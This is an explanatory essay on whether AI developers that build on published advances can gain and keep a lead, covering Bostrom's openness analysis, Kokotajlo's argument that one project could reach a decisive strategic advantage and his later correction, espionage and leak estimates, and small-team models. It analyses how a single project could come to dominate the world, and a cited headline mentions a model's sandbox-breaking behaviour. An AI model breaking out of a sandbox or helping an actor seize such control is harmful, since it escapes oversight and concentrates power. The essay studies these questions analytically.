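# Building on published AI advances: who gains a lead, and how long it lasts

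## What is public in AI, and what counts as a lead

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers usually build on the work of others. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) and an architecture, the design that determines how the model calculates with them. To train such a model, a developer feeds it data and runs a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The total amount of calculation this takes is the training compute. Training begins with pre-training on a vast general collection of text and images, and post-training then turns the result into something people can use. At each step, a developer can borrow a design from a paper, a program from a public library, or sometimes the finished weights.

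Any result that outsiders can use in this way is a public advance. It matters whether a developer that builds on public advances can get ahead of rivals with access to the same ones, and for how long. A developer far in front could gain great power over everyone else, while one only just in front may be unable to slow down for safety work without losing its place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed both concerns in an early analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He pointed out that openness has several dimensions and comes in degrees. A company can publish its code but keep its data private, or publish neither and still sell access to the product.

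### The kinds of public advance

The least that can become public about an AI advance is that it works. In November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that its model Mythos 5.2 had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A rival cannot build anything from that number, but it learns that the level is reachable, which helps it decide where to spend research money.

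News can also be more specific. Moonshot, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, trained the image-processing part of its 2026 model Kimi K3 from scratch instead of starting from a ready-trained component, as is usual. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the release by Diogenes / Oratis, reports that this part performed as well as one built the usual way. A competitor who learns only this can consider dropping a standard step, though the notes caution that the finding may not carry over to small-scale work. The competitor still has to supply the method, data, computing power and people.

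A hosted model gives outsiders more. Customers send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, but never see the weights. A model available only this way is called a closed model. A rival can use it for work such as writing code, and can also train its own model on the answers, which researchers call distillation. For distillation, the rival needs its own model and the computing power to train it.

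The owner of a hosted model also decides which capabilities each customer can use. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the general public with filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers those requests instead. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser filters, and Help Net Security reports that organisations must apply for access to it. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. In June 2026 Anthropic also limited Fable 5's usefulness for building frontier language models, for example in work on pre-training pipelines or chip design. It disclosed this in a passage of the model's documentation that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted. Anthropic later changed the safeguard so that an Opus model, from a less capable line, handles such requests.

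Papers make methods public. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at any moment, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments. It also explains a new optimiser, the rule by which the training program adjusts the weights, and reports that the training run had no "loss spikes", or sudden jumps in the model's errors. A reader learns roughly how much data such a model takes and a remedy for a known kind of instability. The paper does not provide the training text, a data centre, or engineers who can turn a few paragraphs into a program that runs on thousands of chips.

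Published code supplies part of that engineering, and a small example from Kimi K3 gives an idea of how much. K3 handles long texts efficiently because most of its layers keep a running summary of the text and let older content fade by a certain factor at each token. The calculation requires dividing by the accumulated fading. When the fading is strong, the result grows without limit and overflows the compact number format that AI chips use, so Moonshot's earlier design needed a slow workaround. For K3, the company kept the logarithm of the fading factor from dropping below −5 per token. The chips process text in blocks of 16 tokens, so the accumulated logarithm stays above 16 × (−5) = −80, and the result of the division stays below e^80, which the format can hold. K3 therefore doesn't need the workaround and can run the whole calculation on the chip's fastest circuits. A good team could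 rebuild this from the description by Diogenes / Oratis, but it doesn't need to, because Moonshot also released the finished program. The team still has to find data, computing power, and people able to fit the program into its own system.

A rival with trained weights can skip the most expensive part of building a model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) use "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and train further. They stress that the developer cannot recall the weights after release. But the rival must still pay to store and run the model. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), and Moonshot's launch announcement recommended running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI (Kimi, 2026).

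Improving the model takes still more resources. Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more computing power used in post-training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and its score on one of the company's own long programming tests rose from about 56% to 61%. Anybody with the K3 weights could in principle have attempted the same upgrade, but they would also have needed the practice environments. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers in which a model tries out tasks) to train and test K3 alone, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling.

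A rival that had the training data, as well as the code and a full description, could repeat the entire training run and change whatever it liked, if it had the machines and staff. Many releases that developers advertise as open leave the data out, and Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training data and code. Moonshot also withheld K3's training data, though it explained how it collected it, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

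No kind of publication gives other developers computing power. Bostrom wrote in 2016 that if all developers had the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data.

### Why a company can profit from an idea it has published

According to an older economic argument, which Bostrom traces to Joseph Schumpeter, a firm cannot earn back what it spent on research if competitors can use the published ideas for free, so firms will do less research. Bostrom accepts that this effect may be real but gives several reasons why firms would still have some incentive to do research.

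Even when a firm explains its idea freely and no patent protects it, others need time and effort to put it into practice, and until they do, the firm has the market to itself. The firm can also profit from being the first to know that an important technology has become feasible.

A less obvious reason is that doing research teaches the researcher to understand other people's research. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, used that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the field. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) had argued that when ideas leak to competitors, total research spending in an industry may rise, whereas the traditional account holds that leaks discourage research. If a firm must do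 research to learn from others, its own research becomes more valuable when there is more to learn. Their statistical results supported the premise that the ease of learning affects how much firms invest. The work is decades older than the present AI industry, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for its size today.

Kimi K3 is a recent example. The model contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, but uses only 16 of them for each token, so its developer, Moonshot, has to keep a few experts from getting all the work. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had published a method that corrects the imbalance in fixed steps. Moonshot instead calculates the correction directly from the distribution of scores, which genaiassembling describes as a faster and more precise version of DeepSeek's approach. Moonshot could make that improvement because it already trained models of this type,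 and a company without that experience would have got less out of the same paper.

The originator may also own complementary assets, which become more valuable when the idea spreads. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a way to reach difficult ore. Other companies may copy the technique, but the inventor still profits from the ore under its own land. Similarly, a software firm may give a program away and sell advice on how to use it. For an AI developer, the obvious counterpart is a service that runs the model for paying customers. Moonshot operates such a service and protects it through the licence for K3. A business that sells access to language models and takes in more than $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

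Publication also helps with hiring. Bostrom observed that researchers like to work where they can publish, because papers build their reputation with future employers. He thought this motive was strongest among the most capable young researchers. None of these reasons requires a company to publish everything, or to publish immediately. It can publish some results to attract staff and withhold the best ones, and the argument that secrecy widens a lead assumes that companies can do this.

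### Leads in time and leads in ideas

People who say that one developer is "ahead" may mean that it has a lead in ideas or a lead in time. A lead in ideas is the number of useful findings that the leader has and the follower lacks. A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach where the leader is now.

Suppose developers A and B start from the same public advances. A has made twelve further findings, and B has made nine of those twelve, so A's lead in ideas is three findings. If B needs a month to discover each missing finding, one after another, A's lead in time is three months. Now suppose A publishes two of the three, and B needs a week to build each into its system. A's lead in ideas falls to one finding, and its lead in time falls to about six weeks.

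The size of a lead in ideas does not determine the size of the lead in time. If A and B know the same things but B needs eight months to build a data centre that matches A's, A has an eight-month lead in time despite having no lead in ideas. By contrast, a lead of twenty minor findings might take a strong follower a fortnight to close.

The frontier means the most capable systems in existence at a given date, but outsiders see only what companies release. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the independent evaluator METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic sold. A comparison of released models would have missed that difference.

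The largest kind of lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. Whether a lead is that large depends on how fast the holder can turn better AI into economic or military power, and on what everyone else can do in the meantime, so it can't be defined as a fixed number of months or ideas. Bostrom used the term in discussing whether many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check, and doubted that they reliably would.

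### What leading developers publish at the end of 2026

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and the newly founded OpenAI had made openness part of its identity. Ten years later, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret. Two releases from the second half of 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, show the range of current practice most clearly.

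Anthropic publishes a lot about what its models do but very little about how it makes them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, nearly all about tests of ability, safety and behaviour, with only a few paragraphs on training. Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and says it removed duplicates and filtered the rest. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in this part of the Fable 5.2 card. For the earlier Fable 5, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Anthropic does issue a separate *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model it sells in the European Union.

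Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026 with a 47-page report on its training techniques, the obstacles it met and the equipment needed to run the model. *Kimi K3* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that the model's new designs and training recipes together give it about 2.5 times the efficiency of K2.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's service | Download, or Moonshot's service |
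| Size | Undisclosed | 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion active per token |
| Architecture | Undisclosed | Full description, down to the 93 layers and 896 experts |
| Training method | Brief outline | Detailed report |
| Training data | Brief outline | Method of collection, without the data |
| Code | Training code withheld | Six repositories under permissive licences |
| Test results | Extensive | Extensive |

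Even openly released models can reach the public late or in a weaker form. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service for 11 days before releasing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for 12. It also removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training to prevent misuse, and the released model solves 81% of the problems in a hacking test, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

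Anthropic's engineers can therefore study K3's design in full, while Moonshot's can only query Claude and read the test results. People disagree about how much that advantage is worth. Some expect a developer that uses everything others publish, and keeps its own findings secret, to pull steadily ahead. Others think that once there is enough computing power and public knowledge lacks only one idea, a small team that finds the idea could overtake everyone. A third group thinks the developers with the most computing power will lead, because they can have AI systems do the most research, and each gain helps produce the next. Others disagree with all three views and think rivals soon copy whatever works, so no lead built on public advances lasts long.

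## The case that secrecy on top of shared ideas widens a lead

A company that uses everything its rivals publish, and keeps its own best findings to itself, should know more than any of them. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, used this observation to argue that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, even if progress was gradual and many others were working on the same problems. A few months later he noticed a mistake, and in 2021 he published a corrected version in which secrecy still has some value, but much less.

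### The 2019 argument

Kokotajlo (2019) wrote *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* in response to people who expected AI to develop as industry once did, continuously and in many places, with trade and theft spreading each invention. Kokotajlo called this a soft takeoff. These people often cited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had said the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. They doubted that any single project could dominate, because they thought it would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined.

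Kokotajlo accepted the speed Christiano assumed but disputed his conclusion. He imagined several projects that each discover ideas at some rate and choose whether to publish or hide each one. A project can use all the public ideas plus its own hidden ones, so the project with the most hidden ideas also has the most ideas in total.

Suppose the world publishes 900 ideas a year, the leading project hides 12 of its own, and its closest rival hides 10. After five years the leader can draw on 4,560 ideas and the rival on 4,550. The leader discovered only a tiny fraction of the ideas it can use, but it has more than anyone else, and its lead grows by two ideas a year. Kokotajlo added that ideas about AI also speed up research. If a project discovers more when it has more ideas to build on, the gap should grow even faster.

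He then used military history to estimate how large a lead would have to be. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. He expressed such comparisons in Elo ratings, the scores that rank chess players, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of games. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years (under four months) when it is 100 times faster.

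In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early on, which means they keep using public research but stop releasing their own. The leader starts a year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales may cut that to six months, but by then progress is so fast that six months could be decisive. Kokotajlo estimated a 30% or greater chance that, in this kind of future, one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it chose to use it.

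The historical comparison is the weakest part of this case. One reader replied that if the Germany of 1939 had fought in 1910, it would have run out of fuel and munitions, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied its army. The reader also pointed out that the United States invaded Afghanistan with a technological advantage of close to 30 years and still suffered a political defeat. A lead in technology is worth less when its holder depends on others for supplies, or when winning battles does not achieve the aim.

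Kokotajlo's argument also depended on leads of this length being fairly common. Later in 2019 he posted a question online, *How common is it for one entity to have a 3+ year technological lead*, asking for examples and, ideally, statistics. Nobody gave statistics, but people suggested Google's search engine and Xerox PARC, the laboratory that developed much of the personal computer in the 1970s. One person warned that an organisation may be far ahead only because nobody else wants to do the same thing, as with NASA and sending people to the Moon.

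In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, the leading company's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. By Kokotajlo's own conversion, that lead would match 30 years of the Industrial Revolution only if progress were 40 to 120 times faster than it was then.

### Whether a secretive project can pay its way

Christiano's main objection was that a project that sells nothing will have less money than its ordinary competitors, so it will fall behind in computing power and eventually in ideas. Companies let others use their inventions because the others pay, and the payments fund further inventions. Christiano also thought that AI progress depended heavily on computing power, energy, data and other software, all of which cost money, while Kokotajlo put more weight on a few brilliant people talking to one another. And if a project's inventions did make it far more productive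 than everyone else, Christiano argued, it could grow dominant simply by selling products.

Kokotajlo first answered that he thought outside investors could fund a leading project for about five years. He recalled that DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, had never made a profit by 2019 and was losing roughly a billion dollars a year.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, doubted this would work in the fast-growing economy Kokotajlo had assumed. At least a tenth of all economic output might go into AI research, and even Google could not invest on that scale without earning something back. Kokotajlo came to agree. In such a boom, the people who could afford to fund a leading project one year would be poor compared with those funding AI research the next, so if a project sold nothing, its lead would shrink along with its relative funding.

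A government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole booming economy and giving the money to a project that published nothing. The project's budget would rise with everyone else's income. But a state, or a company that depends on one, would then hold the lead.

Dai's simpler suggestion was that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic now do this with their closed models, so Christiano's objection is much weaker than it was. A developer can earn money from a hidden idea as long as customers can't work it out from the product.

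Competitors can sometimes work out an unpublished idea from the finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Competitors could easily notice and reproduce that idea. But a subtle change to the training method may leave no visible trace in the finished model.

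The leader's rivals could also join forces and refuse to share their ideas with it. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to hold together than a trade embargo. A company can keep secrets from the rest of the economy, but the reverse is much harder because somebody will leak or sell the secrets. A coalition tight enough to stop this would have to put a few people in charge, making it another project that might gain a decisive advantage.

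### Kokotajlo's correction

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a more basic problem that neither he nor his critics had noticed. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage.) He had shown that the leader's stock of hidden ideas would grow, and had assumed that the follower would therefore need at least as long as before to catch up.

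He corrected this with a slightly more exact model, in which a project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. Suppose first that every project keeps all its ideas secret. The leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and each doubles its stock every year, so the follower is one year behind. Three years later the leader has 1,600 ideas and the follower has 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower still needs one year to reach the leader's current total.

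The same holds for any starting numbers. If each project's stock grows at a rate of *k* times its size, the follower needs (1/*k*) × ln(leader's stock ÷ follower's stock) years to reach the leader's current stock. Both stocks grow by the same factor, so their ratio and the lead in time stay constant. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that speed up on the ramp to a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

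Real projects also use ideas that others publish. Kokotajlo therefore supposed that the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public sources. In this scenario, most of the leader's progress comes from ideas that help its rival equally. Its lead grows slightly when measured in progress but shrinks dramatically when measured in time.

In a made-up example, a leader is 100 ideas ahead of a follower that gains 100 ideas a year from all sources, so its lead is one year. Then the pace of research everywhere rises tenfold. The leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year, of which 900 are public and 100 are its own. The follower gains the same 900 and finds 90 itself, for a total of 990. After a year, the gap has grown from 100 ideas to 110, but the follower can now cover 110 ideas in 110 ÷ 990 = 0.11 years, or about six weeks. The leader would have needed a gap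 of 990 ideas to keep its one-year lead.

Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader contributes only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and that such leads were reasonably common. But he gave up the argument that a project could easily keep one.

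He listed several advantages that might still lengthen a lead. A company known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, can lobby for rules that keep competitors out, and may get more data from having more customers. These advantages would have to be very strong to offset the automatic shrinkage.

One reader thought the mistake changed only the timing and left the main claim intact. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but said his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread, the less likely any one project is to gain such an advantage. He was right, since the corrected model allows for a dominant project but no longer gives a general reason to expect one.

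### Whether power depends on time or on ideas

A lead that is shorter in time isn't necessarily less powerful. Another reader of the 2021 review asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". He had assumed that power depends on the lead in time, but also that the lead needed to dominate shrinks as progress speeds up, and he suspected that a better model would count ideas.

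The two measures agree if dominance takes a fixed number of ideas. Suppose the world produced 100 ideas a year during the Industrial Revolution, so that a 30-year lead was 3,000 ideas. At 10 times that pace, the world produces 3,000 ideas in 3 years, and at 100 times that pace, in 0.3 years, which are the two ends of Kokotajlo's range.

The correction therefore matters whether a lead is best measured in time or in ideas. If every project hides everything, a one-year lead stays at one year, which amounts to 3,000 ideas once the pace has risen thirtyfold. But a leader that relies on public research for 90% of its ideas is by then only 110 ideas ahead, barely more than when it started.

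A leader that does much more of the research itself is in a better position. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that a takeoff lasting several years might be uneven, and that a single corporation might do 30% of the strategically relevant research. He thought that having this share at the start of the takeoff would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. A company might reach that share if its own AI systems took over much of its research.

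The following table continues the invented example. It shows how long a gap of 100 ideas would take to grow to 3,000 if the pace and the shares stayed constant. The follower's share is the number of ideas it finds and hides, as a percentage of all the ideas the leader gains.

| Leader's in-house share | Follower's own share | At 10 times the old pace | At 100 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
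| 10% | 9% | 290 years | 29 years |
| 30% | 10% | 14.5 years | about 1.5 years |
| 30% | 28% | 145 years | 14.5 years |

Kokotajlo's guess is reasonable if the leader finds 30% of the world's research advances, its nearest rival finds 10%, and research moves at the highest speed. The leader could then reach the threshold within a takeoff of a few years. At the lower speed, it would take far too long. A large share is also not enough by itself, because the gap grows only by the difference between the leader's share and its nearest rival's. A leader with 30% would gain hardly anything on a rival with 28%.

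Power may also depend on how many times larger the leader is. In the example where every project hides everything, the leader always has twice as many ideas as the follower, even though the gap grows from 100 to 800. Similarly, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a 2025 article by Tom Davidson, explains that countries whose economies grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. If growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, a country that is ahead can keep growing relative to the others.

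To see why, suppose that an economy's output equals 1 divided by the number of years left until some date, and that a second economy follows the same path one year later. The first economy is 10% larger than the second ten years before the date, twice as large one year before, and eleven times as large about five weeks before, although its lead in time is still one year. No real economy could follow such a curve to the end, so the outcome depends on how long growth keeps accelerating. Forethought also notes a limit that resembles Christiano's objection. If all countries gain access to the technology at the same time, a country with 25% of world output cannot outgrow the other 75% as long as the others trade among themselves.

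Starting size also matters. Kokotajlo based his 30-year figure on great powers, and one reader objected that it could not simply be applied to a company. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that the conquistador Hernán Cortés began with an even smaller share of Mexico's wealth and people, and ruled the country three years later. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, but did not think the same of a company. In 2021 Kokotajlo explained that he had imagined a company using its technology to help it gain control of the US government through lobbying and activism, rather than through war.

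### When ideas get harder to find

Kokotajlo's model has no limit on discovery, since more ideas always lead to still more. In many fields, though, researchers find the easy ideas first, and each later one takes more work. A reader raised this point in 2021, and Kokotajlo said he agreed but had not tried to model it.

If ideas get harder to find, the leader reaches the harder ones first and slows down while the follower is still making easier discoveries. Suppose a project's stock of ideas is 100 times the square root of the number of years it has been working. After four years, a leader has 200 ideas and a follower that started a year later has 173. Twelve years after that, they have 400 and 387. The follower is still one year behind, but the gap has fallen from 27 ideas to 13. If power depends on the number of ideas, the leader's advantage shrinks even if nothing leaks and nobody publishes.

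The reader who raised the point expected progress to be less smooth. Each capability would have its own easy ideas, so progress would be fast when a project first made headway on it and slower later. A company that opened up a new line of work could then jump ahead in that capability while staying level or behind in others, so a single number for its lead would mean little.

### Leaks and spies

All of these calculations assume that hidden ideas stay hidden. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that faster progress would make secrets easier to keep in one respect, because leaks would not speed up with it. Research might run 10 to 100 times faster, but companies would still consist of people who talk, change jobs and take bribes at the usual rate. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States. England failed to keep its early industrial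 technology to itself, but Kokotajlo thought an entire economy leaks far more than a single AI project.

However, AI ideas are unusually easy to steal. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimated that a spy would have to take only about one kilobyte a month to obtain important recent ideas, compared with two terabytes for a leading model's weights. Dean described this as roughly a million times less, but the two figures imply a factor of two billion. About 1,000 employees at a leading company had fairly broad access to such ideas and could probably reproduce them from memory. Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal something important. For 2026, Dean expected about 2,000 people to have access and assumed that up to 1% of them, or 20 people, would be leaking to the other side. The 1% figure is a guess based partly on the Manhattan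 Project.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways in which outsiders could obtain a company's ideas. They found no strong connection between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, is so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

A criminal case from October 2026 suggests that people do try to obtain AI companies' secrets. US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* (Atkins, 2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research and future products, according to *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (PJ Media, 2026). Staff found the device about two days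 after it was apparently installed. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly taken weights or source code, and investigators had not established whether anyone received a recording. The charges are allegations, and the case doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

A thief still needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen idea, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, so a leak helps a strong rival more than a weak one. A hidden idea can also lose its value without a leak, because others may discover it independently or replace it with something better. According to the RAND report, some ideas give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks, and others for years.

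Stricter security can protect a company's ideas better, but researchers who can't talk freely to colleagues are likely to discover less. The strictest measures in the RAND report include isolated workrooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has roughly estimated how much such measures might achieve. In July 2026 it published a plan to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In a supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the group guessed that about 47% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders if researchers worked inside a guarded site but could go home, and about 14% if they could not leave or send out any information.

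By these figures, a company that moved from the looser rules to the stricter ones would keep 86% of its discoveries secret instead of 53%. It would have more secret discoveries only if the restrictions reduced its total discoveries by less than about 38%. The group says its members are not security experts, and its figures are for sites that American and Chinese auditors would supervise, so they are at best a rough guide to an ordinary company.

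The group expects that even if the leading companies published nearly all their research, only about 67% of the progress would get out, because some of that progress lies in large datasets that would stay private. It still recommends that they publish. Kokotajlo does too, and in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published in 2026, he argued against letting AI projects hoard their secrets.

Leaks may become rarer if AI systems take over the research. Kokotajlo argued this in a 2025 exchange with Davidson in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Few or no humans would then know the important secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe or hire away, and a company could keep its AI systems from leaking more easily than an industry full of people. He also repeated that competitors would take about as long as before to buy a new product, examine it and copy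 it, while the leader moved on at 100 times the old speed.

Davidson doubted that spying had ever been the main way AI ideas spread, and thought published results and products on sale mattered more. He also saw no reason why copying should speed up less than invention. Copiers have the finished product as a clue, and can use AI for the work too.

Davidson had assumed that the leader and the follower had AI of similar quality, while Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader had AI better than human researchers. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would be almost as fast as invention if both sides had similar AI. But he expected a follower whose AI was six months older to copy faster than followers do today and much more slowly than the leader did its own research, so a copied product would probably be obsolete by the time it was ready. Davidson conceded that this was plausible while AI was improving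 that fast, but expected followers to gain access to roughly equal AI once improvement slowed.

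## The case that a small team can win by adding one missing idea

In Kokotajlo's model, every idea is worth about the same, so a leader that hides its findings pulls further ahead only gradually. But a single idea might be worth more than hundreds of others, and a team that found it could pass the leader from far behind. Bostrom considered this possibility in 2016 and argued that openness could make it more likely.

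### When all but one of the ideas are public

If developers share nothing, anyone who wants to build advanced AI must make every discovery and build every component in-house. Bostrom thought this would strongly favour large organisations, unless the successful design turned out to be extremely simple. If they instead share everything, the winner may be whoever adds the last missing insight, and a group's chance of doing that is roughly proportional to its size.

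He illustrated the difference with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Building the AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years has probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding a given idea and p^k of finding them all. A group of *n* researchers who pool their results has probability q = 1 − e^(−rny) for each idea and q^k for all of them. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

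If *ry* is 0.1 and the group has ten members, the lone researcher's chance for any single idea is 9.5% and the group's is 63%.

| Ideas still to find | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | about 1 in 128,000 | 10% | about 13,000 times |
| One (the other four are public) | 9.5% | 63% | about 6.6 times |

The advantage in the second case is less than tenfold because the group gains nothing when two of its members find the same idea.

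Pooling results no longer helps when only one idea is missing. Ten people have the same 63% chance of finding it whether they work separately or together. If five ideas are missing and nobody publishes, the chance that at least one of ten people working separately finds all five is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 10 for the group.

If half of all the researchers looking for the last idea work in small teams, one of those teams will be first half the time. No particular small team is the favourite, though. A team of three competing with a company that has 1,000 researchers on the problem will be first about 0.3% of the time.

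The result also depends on the other four ideas being public, and leading developers now keep many of their findings secret. Suppose a company of ten has found four of the five ideas and published only one of them. The company still has a 63% chance of finding the one idea it lacks, but an outsider working alone must find four, and the chance of that is about 1 in 12,000. A small team can avoid this handicap only if its approach doesn't require the hidden ideas.

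Bostrom did not conclude that openness favours small groups overall. Shared algorithms make computing power more important, and governments and large companies can buy more of it. He thought the outcome would depend on whether hardware or software turned out to be the bottleneck, which nobody knew.

### Hardware overhang

A new idea gives the team that finds it an immediate advantage only if the hardware needed to use it already exists. A hardware overhang means that there is already enough computing power for a much stronger AI and only an idea is missing. Without an overhang, the team must wait for new chips and data centres, which gives rivals time to learn of the idea or find it themselves.

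Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it, five years later. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that developers spent most of those five years scaling up. They now have the data centres. If somebody invents a comparable design in 2030, he argues, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

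This kind of overhang helps the companies that own the hardware. If the new idea works only on 100,000 chips, a team of three must rent them or sell itself to a company that has them, and will probably have to show somebody why the idea is worth funding. The case for a small team is much stronger when the missing idea works on a handful of chips, because the team can then use it without anyone's permission.

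### How long the finder stays alone

Suppose a small team finds such an idea and keeps it secret. If the rest of the field would find it at a constant rate of *L* per year, the team will be the only one that has it for 1/*L* years on average. With *L* = 0.5, that average is two years, but there is a 39% chance that somebody else finds the idea within the first year and a 14% chance that nobody else has found it after four.

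Announcing success shortens the head start, because researchers who had thought the goal was out of reach begin to work on it. If the announcement raises *L* from 0.5 to 2.5, a team that announces at once can expect a head start of about five months, while a team that waits a year to announce can expect about a year.

The team's chance of being first also depends on *L*. If the team would find the idea at a rate of 0.05 per year, that chance is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + *L*).

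| Rate for the rest of the field (*L*) | Chance that the team is first | Average head start if it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per year | 63% | 33 years |
| 0.1 per year | 33% | 10 years |
| 0.5 per year | 9% | 2 years |
| 1.25 per year | 4% | about 10 months |

A small team does best with an idea that few others are looking for. These numbers are only an illustration, since the real rate would change as knowledge accumulated, and leaks would raise it. A head start matters only if the team can turn its idea into a working system before the lead ends.

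### What repeated discoveries suggest about the rate

Researchers have often made the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases. Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that such cases make discoveries look almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators work on the problem.

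Secrecy may delay a rediscovery without preventing it. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an article on Merton's work, recounts that the English scientist Henry Cavendish left many findings that remained unknown after his death, and that others rediscovered them. Merton even suggested that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, including those that only one person happened to make.

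But he also warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody understands well. Historians rarely know how many people tried to solve a problem and failed, so it is unclear how many competent people must work on one before somebody is likely to solve it within a given time. For the same reason, nobody can determine *L* from a list of famous cases.

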